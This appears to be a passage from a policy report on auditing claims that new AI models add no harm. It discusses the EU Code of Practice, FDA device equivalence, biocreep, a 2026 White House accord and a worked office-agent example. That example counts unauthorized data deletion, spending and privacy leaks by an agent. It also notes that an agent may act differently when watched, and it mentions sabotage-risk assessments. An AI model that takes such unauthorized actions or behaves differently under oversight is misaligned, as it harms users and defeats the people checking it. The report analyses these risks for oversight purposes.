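Some outside assessments examine a company's written rules rather than its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

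These grades measure what companies have promised in writing. They don't measure whether a company keeps its promises or how much harm its models do, so a company's score isn't enough to judge whether its model is safe.

All 12 graded companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a developer hasn't said how much harm is too much, an auditor can't test whether a new model exceeds the limit. Vague policies are also harder to violate, which matters in California, where a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own policy.

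### The EU test for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a more explicit definition of "no worse". The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, it requires outside evaluators to test for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. A developer can skip this if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk. (It can also skip it if a genuine search finds no qualified evaluator, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty.)

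The reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must also meet three conditions.

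| Condition | What the developer has to establish | How a riskier model could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| No new route to harm | It foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise | The new route is one that nobody foresaw |
| No higher scores | On relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error | The benchmarks don't cover the ability that matters |
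| No other known difference | It knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk | The developer didn't look hard enough to find one |

The second condition limits what the model can do, not how much harm it causes. The copy of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the benchmarks to measure both general and risk-specific abilities. A developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. But a model that does much more than its predecessor should fail this condition, so its developer would need outside evaluators, which is a sensible way to treat a claim of "more without added harm".

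A developer can also create swap-ins by loosening the safeguards on an unchanged model, as with Fable 5's biology classifier. The benchmark scores might then stay the same, so only the third condition could reveal any added risk. The Code treats versions with different safeguards as separate models for this comparison, so the developer can't ignore the change.

The first and third conditions depend on what the developer foresees or knows, so they share some of the weakness of an ordinary significance test, which a careless study can pass by finding nothing. The Code partly corrects this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about the benchmark scores and other differences, but it doesn't give a number. The developer must justify its use of the exemption in a report to the EU's AI Office, and an auditor could ask the developer to state the margin there.

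A model that passes also receives less scrutiny later. Its developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release to study the risk in question. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer can skip updating its report every six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer does not have to publish summaries of its safety documents. These exemptions let evaluators concentrate on riskier models, but they also make a mistaken comparison less likely to be discovered.

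### US rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long used a similar comparison for medical devices. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Many devices reach patients this way without a clinical trial.

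A device sold before May 1976 can be a predicate even if the FDA never reviewed it. The EU Code treats AI models released before July 2025 in much the same way. In both systems, a new product can be as safe as its reference even if no one has established that the reference was safe.

The ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rub together, shows what such comparisons can miss. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, when data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of earlier devices behind its clearance (its predicates) through 95 devices and more than five decades. Each comparison may have looked reasonable, but together they linked the implant to products very different from it.

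Since 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The maker submits a plan describing the changes it expects, how it will test them and what results it will accept. Once the plan is approved, the maker can update the device within those limits without a new application. This is close to registering a test, and it suits software that changes often. The plan can still omit a harm that nobody expected, and the agreed tests may use old records that contain no swap-ins.

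The same law keeps the baseline fixed. A later device that uses the updated product as its predicate must be compared with the version the FDA originally cleared, not the modified version.

### How small increases add up

Suppose an AI model takes 100 harmful actions per million tasks, and its developer accepts each new release if it causes no more than 10% more harm than the last. The next release can take 110, the one after that 121, and the seventh new release 195. The developer can truthfully report each time that the new model was no worse than its predecessor within the agreed margin, even though the rate of harm has almost doubled over the seven releases. Medical statisticians call the same problem biocreep when each drug in a series passes a non-inferiority trial against the one before.

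An auditor can prevent this by comparing every release with the original model. With a total margin of 10%, the limit stays at 110 however many releases follow. The original model may become too old to run on current tasks, so the developer should also record the limit as an absolute rate, although even a constant rate permits more total harm as use grows.

The EU Code appears to restrict such chains, because a newer model can be a reference only after a full risk assessment, and a model that passed by comparison has skipped parts of one. But a developer might argue that it had completed every part that applied. An auditor should ask when someone last assessed the reference in full. Developers can also extend an old assessment to new models. METR (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its conclusion about the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within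 a stated scope. The limits of that scope then serve as a margin, so auditors should scrutinize them as they would a margin.

Comparisons with rivals can have the same effect across an industry. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each allows its new model a harm rate 10% higher than that of the other's latest. After four releases each, the rate has more than doubled.

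The argument for comparing a model with its rivals is that it adds little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The EU Code applies this reasoning to theft. Its security requirements don't cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The reasoning is weaker for harms to ordinary users. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second that does so equally often can harm people who would never have used the first.

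### The White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed with President Trump in September 2026. The agreement had no deadlines, but the companies later agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

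*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

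A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The audit's value will depend on whether the auditor can inspect test logs and decision records or has to rely on company statements. The minimum standards are also internal, so the six companies may adopt different ones. An auditor who starts in December may have to wait a month to learn which standards to audit against. If the auditors work at level 1 and start at the end of the year, their first findings could arrive in early 2027. The findings would be much more useful if the companies agreed to publish them.

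### An audit procedure

An auditor can combine the methods from lending, medicine and AI testing into one procedure.

1. **Restate the claim.** Write down which cases it covers, which system is the baseline, which harm counts and how large an increase still counts as "no worse". The baseline should be the system in use now, with a fixed earlier reference to detect drift.
2. **Ask for the four-group table.** It should give the number of cases in each group and any known harm.
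3. **Count the swap-ins with known outcomes.** Exclude predicted outcomes, and list results from simulations separately from results in use.
4. **Calculate the break-even rate and the bounds.** Do this for each meaning of "no added harm" that the claim allows.
5. **Ask for every run.** This includes rejected candidates, abandoned tests and commissioned studies. Discount the reported gain if the developer selected the best of several.
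6. **Check for population shift.** Compare the test cases with the cases the system will meet, including new kinds that its release may attract.
7. **Decide.** Accept the claim, accept it in stages, or refuse it.

The auditor can accept the claim if the upper limit on the rate of harm among swap-ins is below the break-even rate, and the evidence comes from the right system and the right kinds of case. If the best estimate is below the break-even rate but the upper limit is above it, the auditor can get the missing evidence from a staged release, as long as harm appears quickly and the developer can repair it. The auditor should refuse the claim if the best estimate is too high, if a mistake could be severe and irreversible, or if the developer withholds the runs.

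Refusing the claim doesn't mean banning the system. It means that nobody should rely on the statement that harm won't rise.

### An agent that does 30% more tasks unattended

Suppose a company's AI agent handles two million office tasks a month. It completes one million unattended, and a person approves its actions on the rest. The developer offers a new agent and claims it "does 30% more tasks unattended with no added harm". The auditor defines harm as deleting data, spending money or revealing private information without permission. The four-group table follows.

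| Group | Tasks a month | Harmful actions with the old agent | Harmful actions with the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended with both | 980,000 | 90 | 90 (assumed) |
| Swap-outs (only the old agent works unattended) | 20,000 | 10 | 1 (estimated) |
| Swap-ins (only the new agent works unattended) | 320,000 | 16 | unknown |
| Supervised with both | 680,000 | 34 | 34 (assumed) |

The auditor would have to check the assumed figure of 90 for the new agent, because two agents may do the same task differently.

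If "no added harm" means the same rate of harmful actions per unattended task, the limit is the old agent's rate of 100 per million. The new agent can cause 130 harmful actions in its 1.3 million unattended tasks. Subtracting the 90 leaves 40 for the swap-ins, so the break-even rate is 125 per million.

If the claim is that total harm stays the same, the limit is the old total of 150. The other three groups account for 125, which leaves 25 for the swap-ins, or 78 per million. This version is stricter because supervised tasks cause little harm to begin with.

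The developer's evidence is a test of 2,000 swap-in tasks in which the agent took no harmful action. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 per million, which is 12 times the more lenient break-even rate. At 1,500 per million, the swap-ins would produce 480 harmful actions a month, and the total would rise from 150 to 605. The test result is therefore consistent with both no added harm and a quadrupling of harmful actions.

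The other steps weaken the evidence further. Suppose the developer's records show that this was the sixth candidate, and that it tested each one on a new set of 2,000 tasks. If all six had a true rate of 1,000 per million, each would have about a 14% chance of a clean result, and there would be a 58% chance of at least one clean result. The auditor then finds that only 300 of the 2,000 test tasks involved customer accounts, but half of the swap-ins do. For account tasks, the upper limit on the rate is 1%, which would allow 1,600 harmful actions a month.

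The auditor should refuse the claim as it stands but could accept it in stages. People already supervise the swap-in tasks, so the developer can let the new agent propose actions on them and record every harmful one before it takes effect. With 95,000 such tasks, the agent passes the test for the limit of 125 per million if it proposes at most six harmful actions. An agent with a true rate of 50 per million would pass about 80% of the time. The company has enough swap-ins to finish this test in about nine days. Testing against the stricter limit of 78 per million would take about 530,000 tasks, or seven weeks.

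Supervisors can miss mistakes in this stage, and an agent may behave differently when people are checking its work. The next stage should therefore let the agent handle randomly chosen swap-ins unattended, in small batches with enough time between them for harm to surface. It should stop at the seventh harmful action. If the true rate were 1,500 harmful actions per million tasks, the seventh would occur after about 4,700 tasks.

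### Whether such standards would block useful systems

Critics could object that a developer can rarely prove that harm won't rise, so strict standards would keep good systems out of use. The losses from delay can be large. If each of the 320,000 swap-ins takes five minutes to supervise, the company spends about 26,700 hours a month on supervision. Keeping the old arrangement can also harm people. Women whose cancers standard screening missed, and South African applicants who lost their jobs after a lender turned them down, were worse off because a useful change had not yet reached them.

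The agent example partly supports the objection. Even at 1,500 per million, the new agent would cause only 464 more harmful actions a month on the swap-ins than supervised work does. Releasing it immediately would still save labour overall if the average harmful action took less than about 57 hours of work to fix. A company might reasonably take that risk with its own files, but its case would be much weaker if it kept the savings while its customers bore the losses.

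But this is an argument for using the agent despite some added harm, and the developer claimed there would be none. The developer could instead say that the agent does 30% more tasks unattended and that tests put the rate of harm on the new tasks below 1,500 per million. This more modest claim can meet the standard because it doesn't go beyond the evidence, as the original claim did, and it would let buyers weigh the benefit against the risk.

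Auditing costs are a more serious difficulty for small developers. A level 1 audit could cost more than a small company earns from its product, and a rule that only large companies can afford to follow would reduce competition. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to the most capable systems, with level 1 as the minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also argue that audits can speed up adoption by reassuring cautious buyers. Leaders of the US aviation industry supported federal safety rules in the 1920s because they expected the rules to help aircraft succeed commercially. This precedent shows that an industry can want regulation, but it doesn't show that AI audits would speed up adoption.

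The objection is strongest for very rare, very severe harms. To show that a catastrophe happens less than once in ten million tasks, a developer would need 30 million tasks without one, a test it couldn't ethically run. Indirect evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks an ability needed to cause the harm, may justify a release, but the developer should describe it as an argument that the risk is low, not as a measurement that harm hasn't risen.
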